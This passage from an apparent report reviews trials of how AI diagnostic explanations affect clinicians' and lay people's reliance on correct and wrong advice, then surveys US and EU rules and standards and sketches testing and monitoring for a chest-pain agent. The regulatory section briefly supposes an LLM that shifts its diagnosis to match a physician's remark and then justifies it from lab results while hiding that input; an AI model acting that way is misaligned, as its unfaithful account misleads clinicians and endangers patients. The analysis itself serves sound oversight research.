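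Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu's explanation is that physicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion in the first place. This is plausible, but the trial is a weak test of it because the physicians were rarely right to begin with, and bad advice can't make someone who is already wrong less accurate. The physicians saw about 380 wrong diagnoses from the AI. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with the right answer in about 44 of those cases, or 11 for each display, which is far too few to show whether one kind of explanation makes physicians abandon right answers.

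The physicians also rejected much of the model's correct advice. The model was right in about 80% of cases, but after seeing its answer, the physicians ranked the right disease first in only about a third. Their three diagnoses included the right disease in about 60% of cases, so some physicians treated the AI's answer as a possibility without ranking it first. They may have rejected wrong advice partly because they were generally reluctant to follow advice.

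A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is a fairer test of expertise. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they missed every case that the AI got wrong, and the share was about 7 percentage points higher among the students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But this label can also fit people who didn't follow the AI and simply didn't know the answer. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI completely would still have about a 74% chance of missing all of the two or three cases that the AI got wrong, and so of being labeled deferential.

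The same problem affects another widely repeated finding, that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay people started with lower accuracy than the others (65.8% against 72.5%), but the definition of "deferential" produces some of this gap, because less accurate people are more likely to get those cases wrong anyway.

One apparent benefit of LLM explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. Physicians who know when they are unsure can order another test or ask a colleague, a benefit that a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

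### Whether the AI's answer should come first

About half the participants judged each image before they saw the AI's answer, and the rest saw it immediately. Xu and colleagues say in their summary that showing the answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

Their detailed results are weaker than this. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by only half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and neither difference was significant. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but this could also be due to chance.

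Among physicians, the largest increase in deference was 19 percentage points, with LLM explanations. This seems to be the basis for the strong deference that Columbia DBMI described. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so the increase amounts to three or four people. It was also measured with the label that does not distinguish deference from not knowing the answer.

This trial doesn't show that the order changed how often clinicians ended up right, but judging first may still be worthwhile for the practice it gives them.

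### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

A 2026 trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reports a much larger benefit. In the trial, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quizzes. Each case included a short history and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

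| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points (95% interval) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

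The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also right.

In the last column, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed 30% of the wrong advice, and those who saw almost no reasoning followed between 25% and 31%. Step-by-step reasoning appears to help radiologists spot errors only when it is compared with the list of five. These results don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the LLM's errors.

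The groups also saw different advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. It got 16 of the 20 cases right that way, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis and 13 when it gave a list, counting only the first item. Each case counts for five percentage points of accuracy. If right advice could raise the share of radiologists who got a case right from almost none to more than 90%, one extra right case would add at most about 4.6 points, less than the 7.2-point gap between step-by-step reasoning and the single diagnosis. Three extra right cases would add at most about 14 points, more than the 9.7-point gap between step-by-step reasoning and the list.

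One case in the trial shows how much the content varied. A 59-year-old woman had tumours in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. GPT-4's step-by-step answer gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye. The list omitted melanoma and offered cancer spread from elsewhere, three other diseases of the eye socket and an inflammatory disease. Radiologists who did worse with the list may simply have had worse advice.

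Spitzer and colleagues tried several corrections. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage, with odds of a right answer about 1.7 times those for the single diagnosis. But the cases that GPT-4 gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, so the adjustment may not fully separate the effect of wrong advice from that of a hard case. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three forms of advice were right or all were wrong, the radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists working alone got 77.6% of those cases right, which suggests the cases were fairly easy, so this test is also weak.

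The gain from step-by-step reasoning over working alone fell from 12.2 points to 4.6 after adjusting for decision time, the length of GPT-4's text and the length of the radiologists' answers. The adjusted figure may be too low, because if step-by-step reasoning works by making radiologists think for longer, adjusting for time removes part of the real benefit. The effect of length is also hard to separate from the effect of format, because the single diagnosis averaged 63 words and the step-by-step version 189.

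After that adjustment, step-by-step reasoning was only 2.5 points ahead of the single diagnosis. Subtracting the most that one extra right case could have added leaves nearly the same figure. With about 25 radiologists in each group, this difference could well be noise. So the trial gives good evidence that GPT-4's best advice helped radiologists, but little evidence that its reasoning did. GPT-4 alone scored higher than every group of radiologists, so no group achieved complementary performance.

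The poor result for the list matters for any agent that reports a differential. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named diagnoses look complete and so discourage people from thinking of a sixth. GPT-4 ranked its list but gave no probabilities, so radiologists could not tell how much more likely the first diagnosis was than the rest. The list in the cabin should therefore include an entry for "none of these" as well as its probabilities.

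### Explanations that point to a place on the image

An explanation can also be a mark on a scan, which a radiologist can check by looking. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, tested such marks with 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries, who looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: alone, with the AI's answer, and with both its answer and annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, describes the version of the study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and reports that the AI was right on 80% of the scans.

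Rejecting right advice did more harm than following wrong advice, partly because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. When the AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, a reader has 40 chances to reject a right answer and 10 to follow a wrong one. If she rejects 10% of the right answers and follows 30% of the wrong ones, she makes four errors by rejecting advice and three by following it. With a less accurate AI, the result could reverse even if those percentages stayed the same.

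Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. According to Yesil, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.84 compared with no AI. That figure includes the benefit of being told the correct answer, and it excludes scans on which the AI was wrong, so it doesn't measure the annotations' effect on over-reliance. Readers were not significantly faster with annotations.

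Annotations probably help radiologists catch an AI's false alarms more than its missed bleeds. A radiologist can look at a wrongly marked spot and see normal tissue. When the AI misses a bleed, there is no mark to check, and the unmarked scan may reassure her.

Dermatologists have also benefited a little from explanations designed to resemble their own. In 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reported that such explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI, but these results don't show whether they rejected more of its errors. A 2025 follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists, counting melanomas and harmless moles equally, was 79.9% using AI without explanations and 82.7% with them. But while 34 dermatologists did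 better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Some of the declines will be noise, but a hospital that adopts the explanations for their average benefit should still watch for physicians whose accuracy they reduce.

### Doubting the advice but accepting it anyway

Clinicians can doubt bad advice and still accept it. In a pilot study reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and a recommendation, drafted by GPT-4 and reviewed by a physician. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

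Participants rated the wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower for trust on a seven-point scale but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They rejected about one in six of the right ones, though this includes some cases in which they did not answer within the 45-second limit.

The participants had good reason to be careful, because they learned after each case whether the recommendation was right and lost points for accepting a wrong one. Yet designers who measured only trust would have thought the agent was working well, because participants trusted it less when they should have.

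The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations caused the problem. The participants came from a paid online panel and reported their own credentials. Most were nurses, who may not usually make such diagnoses alone. The AI was also wrong more than half the time, and a hospital would not buy a system like that. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. Dermatologists are used to judging skin images, which probably explains some of the difference.

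Ratings of explanations predict performance no better than ratings of trust do. In the radiology trial, perceived helpfulness was similar across the groups, but accuracy differed. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, while the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactuals. This may help designers write for each audience, but it doesn't show which explanations help either group catch errors.

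### Why the results differ

The table compares the trials that tested the AI's answer with an explanation against the answer alone. The entries on whether people could check the explanation are judgements based on the task.

| Trial | Task | AI right in | Could people check the explanation? | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Melanoma or harmless mole | 83% | Hardly | +2.9 points with LLM text, but more harm when the AI was wrong |
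| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Name a skin disease from a photograph | About 79% | Partly, without the patient's history | −8.1 points with LLM text, possibly chance |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists | Name a disease from a scan and short history | 65–80%, depending on the format | Yes, against the scan and history | +7.2 points with step-by-step reasoning, partly from better advice |
| Gaube and colleagues, mixed experience | Bleeding or none on a head scan | 80% | Yes, where there was a mark | Less under-reliance |

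The trials differ in several ways at once, so the table can't show which difference matters most. The most likely candidate seems to be whether people can check the explanation, which would also account for much of the effect of expertise. If the explanation is "irregular border", a dermatologist can look at the photograph and judge whether the border is too irregular, but a lay person who has never compared a melanoma with a harmless mole can't.

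Expertise helps only when clinicians have enough information to apply it to. The Dokkyo physicians, who had only a written case and a list of diagnoses, did not recognize most of the wrong lists as wrong. Choudhury and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment led by Gaube in which substantial subgroups of radiologists, and of physicians with less training in radiology, repeatedly followed inaccurate advice.

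The AI's accuracy determines how often a persuasive explanation leads people to the right answer, as the figures for lay people show. It may also affect some patients more than others. Xu and colleagues trained their models to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin, and the models' advice cut the gap in lay people's accuracy between the two from 3.3 points to 1.7. They compare this with an earlier study by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI with 84% accuracy also reduced the gap among primary care physicians, while one with 47% accuracy widened it.

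The trials support conflicting advice on whether clinicians should make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians diagnose first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Both could be right, since early advice has more influence, which helps only if the AI is reliable. A hospital might reasonably show the AI's answer first for the types of cases where the AI has a strong record, and ask for the physician's diagnosis first for the rest.

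Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to do better than people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. If an explanation flagged an unusual image, the physician would know that her own judgement was more likely to be better. None of the displays in these trials did this directly.

All the LLMs in these experiments date from 2023. Current models make different, and probably fewer, errors and write more convincingly, so the exact gains and losses won't apply to them. The problem of people following fluent text they can't check may well get worse.

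### From test cases to patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from test cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, 53 of which dealt with explanations or with communicating uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported that explanations or confidence scores improved understanding and diagnostic accuracy, and 22 found that the format mattered because some formats added to workload or caused over-reliance. The two groups total 60, so at least seven studies found both.

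About 86% of all the studies reported a positive result, but Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as an estimate of how well such teams work. Researchers chose their own outcomes, which included whether users accepted the system. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 can't show whether the team did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

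Some studies in the review took place in live care. A randomised trial of decision support for asthma counted patients' attacks and the cost of their treatment. A study of automatic sepsis alerts recorded deaths and how often staff acted on an alert. These outcomes matter more than scores on test cases, but such studies evaluate a whole system rather than its explanations. Surveys of working clinicians can show how useful they find a tool, but not how many of its errors they catch. For example, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian asked radiologists for their views of a tool for detecting brain bleeds in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*.

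In another trial from the review, AI screened obstetric patients for a weak heart using a digital stethoscope and heart tracings. Patients who screened positive then had an ultrasound of the heart to confirm the result. Like the portable sensor in the cabin, the ultrasound tests the diagnosis without anyone having to judge the AI's reasons. But it catches only false alarms, because a patient whom the AI wrongly clears doesn't get an ultrasound unless a clinician asks for one.

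A hospital that already uses a diagnosing agent could test the agent's explanations in real cases. Physicians would first record their own diagnosis. The software would then show the agent's diagnosis and confidence in every case, but show the explanation only in a random selection of cases. Later tests would show who was right. At the rates in the CORA trial, detecting a serious fall in self-reliance would take at least 2,560 decisions with the explanation and as many without it. A large radiology department might collect these within a few months, though it would need longer with a more accurate agent.

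## Meeting the rules and standards for diagnostic agents

A hospital that ran such a test would do more than nearly any rule requires. Most laws and standards require the supplier of a diagnostic agent to give users information. Very few require anyone to measure what users do with it, although clinicians in several trials had plenty of information and still accepted wrong diagnoses.

### The American test: can the clinician check the basis?

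In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that diagnoses disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier. Unlike the guidance, the Act is binding, and it exempts only software that meets all four of its conditions.

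1. **Inputs.** It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as the trace of an electrocardiogram (ECG).
2. **Medical information.** It works with material such as symptoms, guidelines, a written radiology report or a single test result.
3. **Recommendations.** It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. **Independent review.** It lets her review the basis for a recommendation herself, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

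The condition on independent review is the closest American law comes to requiring an explanation. To help developers meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was built and tested and with what data. For each patient, the output should include the relevant facts and any missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant information first, with more detail available, as in the layered displays that designers already use.

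Two of the FDA's examples show how much explanation it expects. Software that suggests treatments for kidney failure qualifies if it identifies the practice guidelines behind its suggestions, shows how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria, and flags missing data. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not qualify, because the clinician can't see which facts the software took from the patient's record or which of them influenced the recommendation. This is so even though its developers disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites.

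The exemption doesn't cover software for urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because the system didn't prompt them. Software that detects a stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, however well it explains its output. That seems right, because an explanation can't protect the patient if nobody has time to read it.

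The agency hasn't defined "time-critical", though. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the January revision moved this limit from the condition on recommendations to the one on independent review without clarifying it. Developers have to work from examples. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may escape oversight, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours will not.

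Software that analyses images is also a device, even if it only lists possible diagnoses for a clinician to consider, because it fails the exemption's condition on inputs. Adding a heat map to the scan therefore cannot help a developer qualify for the exemption.

Under the exemption, an agent that explains its recommendations well can reach clinicians without the FDA reviewing any evidence that it works. The agency says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. It doesn't ask whether clinicians reject more wrong recommendations as a result. The Dokkyo physicians had time to judge the AI's lists and still missed most of the wrong ones.

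LLMs widen the gap. Under the guidance, recommendations should rest on inputs that don't leave out material information. If an LLM changes its diagnosis to match a physician's passing remark and then justifies it from the laboratory results, its explanation leaves out the input that changed the diagnosis. A reviewer would find this only by running a faithfulness test that compares the diagnosis with and without the remark, and the guidance doesn't call for one.

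Developers whose software counts as a medical device have to give the FDA evidence suited to its risk. For software that helps radiologists read scans, this evidence has often included studies comparing how well radiologists read with and without the software. These studies measure how well the radiologist and software perform together, but they don't always measure whether radiologists rely on the software too much.

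In 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask developers to communicate a device's purpose, performance, limitations and, when available, its logic, and to consider who needs each item and when. The principles are not binding and don't prescribe any evidence.

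### The label that few clinicians read

Another American rule covered predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software for these records. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that from January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These covered who built and funded the tool, which patients it was intended for, its known risks, training data and performance, and how its developers would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

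ONC has withdrawn both requirements in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule usually called HTI-5. The rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms should be left to the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

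TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements. Some commenters replied that the main readers had always been the people who choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software, not clinicians at the bedside.

A list of general facts about a tool can't show a physician whether the tool's current diagnosis is wrong, so it isn't surprising that few physicians looked at the list. But a purchasing committee could learn from the same list that the developer had never tested the tool on patients like theirs, so low readership among physicians is poor evidence about the list's value to the committee.

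Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device rules, and after the withdrawal, as Nonalgorithmic notes, the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum for them. ONC also reduced the evidence it requires. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that developers of certified software may now attest to safety-enhanced design instead of testing finished designs and reporting the results. They also no longer submit plans for testing in real use. The earlier requirements produced some of the little information a hospital could get about how people used the software, although they didn't address explanations.

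Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to oversight of AI in its next rule, HTI-6. Until then, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes has to require them in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for them again with every update.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act has no exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. The Act applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, here the hospital. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess under the device rules. The Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in at least class IIa, and devices in that class need such an assessment. If a wrong decision could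 cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the highest.

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions on the system's purpose, its accuracy, its foreseeable risks, its performance for particular groups and the arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must also cover the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly require a reason for each diagnosis.

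Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. A hospital might try to satisfy this with a training slide or an on-screen warning, but awareness alone may achieve little. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians trusted wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

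The Act sets no limit on over-reliance and doesn't require providers to measure it. But Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, so an assessor could reasonably ask for evidence that they can. The best evidence would be a trial showing how often clinicians overrode the system's real errors. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs.

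Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that a deployer bases on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It goes to the person affected, usually after the decision, so it can't help a physician catch an error before she acts. The right also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage but not ordinary diagnosis. An agent that only ranks possible causes for a physician may therefore fall outside Article 86, while one that also decides which emergency patients she sees first may fall within it.

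The July 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, delayed these high-risk duties until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage agent could therefore face the earlier date. The European Commission has separately proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices, so providers should check the rules again before planning around 2028.

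The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime. It requires providers to evaluate the device clinically, control the risks from mistakes in use, and monitor the device after sale. A provider can put the documents for this regulation and the AI Act in one technical file. The device rules may prove more useful than the AI Act for explanations, because a provider that relies on an explanation to prevent a mistake should have to show that the explanation prevents it.

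### Standards for displays, aircraft and spacecraft

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from an international engineering association, grades transparency from 0 to 5. It has separate scales for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, because an investigator may need a full log that would be useless to a pilot. The levels for users are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the user gets | In the cabin |
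|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A diagnosis |
| 1 | Documentation of how the system behaves | A manual on the agent |
| 2 | Interactive training | Simulated faults |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | "Airflow is normal, so the fan is unlikely." |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | "If the portable sensor reads high, I would replace the bed." |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | A running account during the repair |

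In the 1970s, MYCIN's WHY command did roughly what level 3 requires. Level 4 is more useful for catching errors, because the operator can test the agent's answer. But a higher level isn't always better. The students who watched the treasure hunt gave their lowest ratings to a justification at every turn. The levels describe only the kind of explanation an agent offers, so a tester still has to check whether its explanations are faithful.

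ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification, describes what different people want explanations to achieve and the methods that might help. It can help a designer and a customer agree on terms, but it is not proof that an explanation works.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has more demanding guidance for companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation. It distinguishes explanations for a system's users from those for developers and investigators. Applicants should fit the detail and timing of an explanation to the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and should show that the explanation is valid. Few other texts require evidence about the explanation. Even with a valid, timely explanation, a pilot may still accept a wrong diagnosis.

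NASA's human-systems standard, NASA-STD-3001, applies to the agency's crewed programmes and, through contracts, to their suppliers. It requires interfaces that support situation awareness and keep workload within limits, and it calls for tests with people. An agent like Daphne would have to meet those requirements, but it could do so without anyone measuring how often the crew followed its wrong diagnoses.

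### Guidelines for reporting trials

Three guidelines set out what researchers should report when they test medical AI, but they are binding only where a journal or funder requires them. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, in which an agent can do well before any clinician has used it. Under CONSORT-AI, which covers randomised trials, researchers should report how the AI's output contributed to decisions and how they analysed its errors.

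DECIDE-AI applies to small, early studies in live care and comes closest to requiring data on reliance. Under it, researchers should report how far users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its recommendations, and whether they changed their minds because of it. It does not require researchers to split these results by whether the system was right.

| Text | Whom it binds | What users must learn | Evidence of compliance | Does it ask for measured reliance? |
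|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Developers of software for clinicians | The basis for each recommendation | Labelling and output, sometimes usability tests | No |
| FDA device rules | Device makers | Use, limits and performance | Data suited to the risk | Sometimes, in studies with readers |
| FDA, Health Canada and MHRA principles | Nobody | Purpose, performance, limits, logic if available | None prescribed | No |
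| ONC source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | Developers of certified record software | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Certification | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers | How to interpret and use the output | Technical file and instructions | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers, with related duties for deployers | Limits and the risk of over-reliance | Technical file and oversight measures | Not explicitly |
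| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers, for listed uses | The person affected learns the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The explanation given | No |
| IEEE 7001 | Whoever adopts it | Depends on the level chosen | Assessment against that level | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Whoever adopts it | Nothing fixed | None prescribed | No |
| EASA guidance | Applicants who use it to seek approval | Explanations suited to task and time | Evidence that explanations are valid | Not directly |
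| NASA-STD-3001 | NASA programmes and their suppliers | What they need for situation awareness | Tests with people | No |
| DECIDE-AI | Authors, if a journal requires it | – | A published report | Partly: agreement and changes of mind |
| CONSORT-AI | Authors, if a journal requires it | – | A published report | No, but it asks how output affected decisions |
| STARD-AI | Authors, if a journal requires it | – | A published report | No |

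### An agent for chest pain

Suppose a hospital wants an LLM agent to rank the possible causes of patients' chest pain. The agent reads the notes, the vital signs, the ECG report and the troponin blood test for heart damage. For one patient, it estimates a 40% chance of a heart attack, 25% of a clot in the lung, 20% of reflux, 5% of a tear in the aorta and 10% of none of these. It also gives its reasons and links to the results it used.

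Under the FDA's guidance, the agent's legal status depends on where physicians use it and what it reads.

| Version | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, for pain that has come and gone for weeks; reads notes, a written ECG report and single test results | Possibly exempt | The FDA gives a similar example of a differential for a clinician to review |
| Emergency department, same inputs | Device | The decision is urgent |
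| Either place, reads the ECG trace itself | Device | It analyses a pattern |
| Either place, tracks troponin over several hours | Probably a device | The FDA treats troponin readings over 24 hours as a pattern in one example |

The second row is close to certain because the FDA lists a nearly identical tool as an example of a device. That tool uses ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. Whether the same software is exempt from regulation could therefore depend on where in the hospital it is used.

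Even the clinic version might not qualify as non-device software. The FDA expects a description of the data behind the algorithm, and a hospital that rents a general-purpose LLM may have no way to find out what its developer trained it on. Testing the agent on the hospital's own patients would make up for some of this missing information. It is also hard to argue that the decision is never urgent, because some patients who walk into a clinic with chest pain are having a heart attack. The hospital should probably plan from the start for the agent to be regulated as a device.

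It would then need a set of documents. Each should contain something a physician or an assessor could prove wrong.

| Document | What it would contain for this agent |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults with chest pain; emergency physicians as users; never the only reason to send a patient home |
| Inputs | The source and maximum age of each result, and what the agent does when one is missing |
| Model record | Exact model version, instructions to the model, and the documents it can retrieve |
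| Performance | Accuracy and calibration for each dangerous cause, including by sex, age and ethnic group |
| Instructions for physicians | Known errors, how to override the agent, and when to ignore it |
| Risk file | Each harmful mistake and what is meant to prevent it |
| User-test report | How often physicians accepted right rankings and rejected wrong ones |
| Change and monitoring plans | Which updates are allowed, what tests each must pass, and who can switch the agent off |

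The risk file needs particular care because both missed and false diagnoses can do harm. A patient with a heart attack may die if a physician sends him home, and a patient with a tear in the aorta may die if a physician mistakes it for a heart attack and gives drugs that prevent clotting. If the file names the explanation as the protection against the second mistake, the user test should include a case in which the patient has an aortic tear and the agent gives a convincing argument for a heart attack.

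The tests could run in this order.

1. Run the agent on past patients whose final diagnoses are known, then again with results missing or out of date.
2. Add a physician's guess to the notes, and separately change a result that the agent cites. Check whether the ranking and the reasons change as they should.
3. Have emergency physicians use it in simulated shifts, with interruptions and real agent errors. Record their diagnoses before and after they see its ranking, and include a group that sees it at once, as they would in practice.
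4. Run the agent silently on live patients, so that nobody sees its answers, and compare them with later findings.
5. Start with a small live study that follows DECIDE-AI. If it goes well, run a randomised trial that follows CONSORT-AI.

Simulated shifts are the step a hospital will most want to skip, but they are the only one before live use that shows whether the explanation helps people under pressure.

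### Watching the agent after release

Counting serious errors is necessary but slow. Suppose the hospital treats 500 heart attacks a year, and in testing the agent left heart attack out of its top three causes in 2% of such cases. The hospital would then expect 10 misses a year, or 20 if an update doubled the rate. An alarm set at 16 misses in a year would go off by chance in about 5% of years at the old rate, and would have about an 84% chance of catching the doubling within a year. By the time it went off, the new version could have been in use for most of a year.

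The hospital should therefore run the old and new versions on the same 500 past heart attacks before it switches. That would reveal a similar change before any patient was at risk and show which patients only the new version misses. The FDA lets device makers get some updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which could include this comparison as a test.

Past cases can't reveal every problem. If the laboratory adopts a troponin test with a different normal range, an unchanged agent may start to misread the results. Monitoring should therefore cover the inputs as well as the diagnoses. Someone also has to follow up with the patients who went home. Without follow-up, the hospital will count a missed heart attack as a success unless the patient comes back.

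It should also record what physicians did with the agent's advice. Such records can show how often clinicians overrule an AI. In one Medicare pilot, AI helped decide whether to approve treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned about problems in the pilot only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records.

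That figure doesn't show that the reviewers were right, and a high override rate can mean either a poor agent or stubborn physicians. The chest-pain log should therefore include the final diagnosis and, for a sample of patients, the physician's diagnosis before she saw the agent's, so that the hospital can keep calculating both reliance measures. If physicians begin to give up correct diagnoses more often when the agent is wrong, the hospital has a safety problem even if overall accuracy is rising.

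### Should the law require an explanation?

None of these laws clearly requires a diagnosing agent to give a reason for every diagnosis, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that they shouldn't, because current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. Clinicians who look at a heat map, for instance, may assume that the model based its decision on the same features they would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather have developers and hospitals validate the system thoroughly. The philosopher Alex London made a related point in 2019 when he noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective.

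Others think relying on validation alone gives up too much. Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine, including patients' ability to make informed choices. Validation also can't reveal that the troponin result a physician is looking at belongs to another patient. Unlike a drug, however, an agent can identify the blood sample it relied on, so the physician can check the name on the tube.

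The experiments give each side some support. GPT-4V's fluent explanations misled lay people about moles, as Ghassemi and colleagues might have predicted. But explanations that people could check, such as marks on head scans or readings from a robot's extra sensor, did help.

Developers could easily satisfy a law that required only "an explanation", because an LLM can produce a persuasive paragraph for any diagnosis. A better law would require the agent to show its inputs, missing data, confidence and strongest alternative diagnosis, with links to the original results. Developers of high-risk agents should also have to report how often users accepted right diagnoses and rejected wrong ones. They can include a written rationale if it improves those figures, but should leave it out if it makes them worse.

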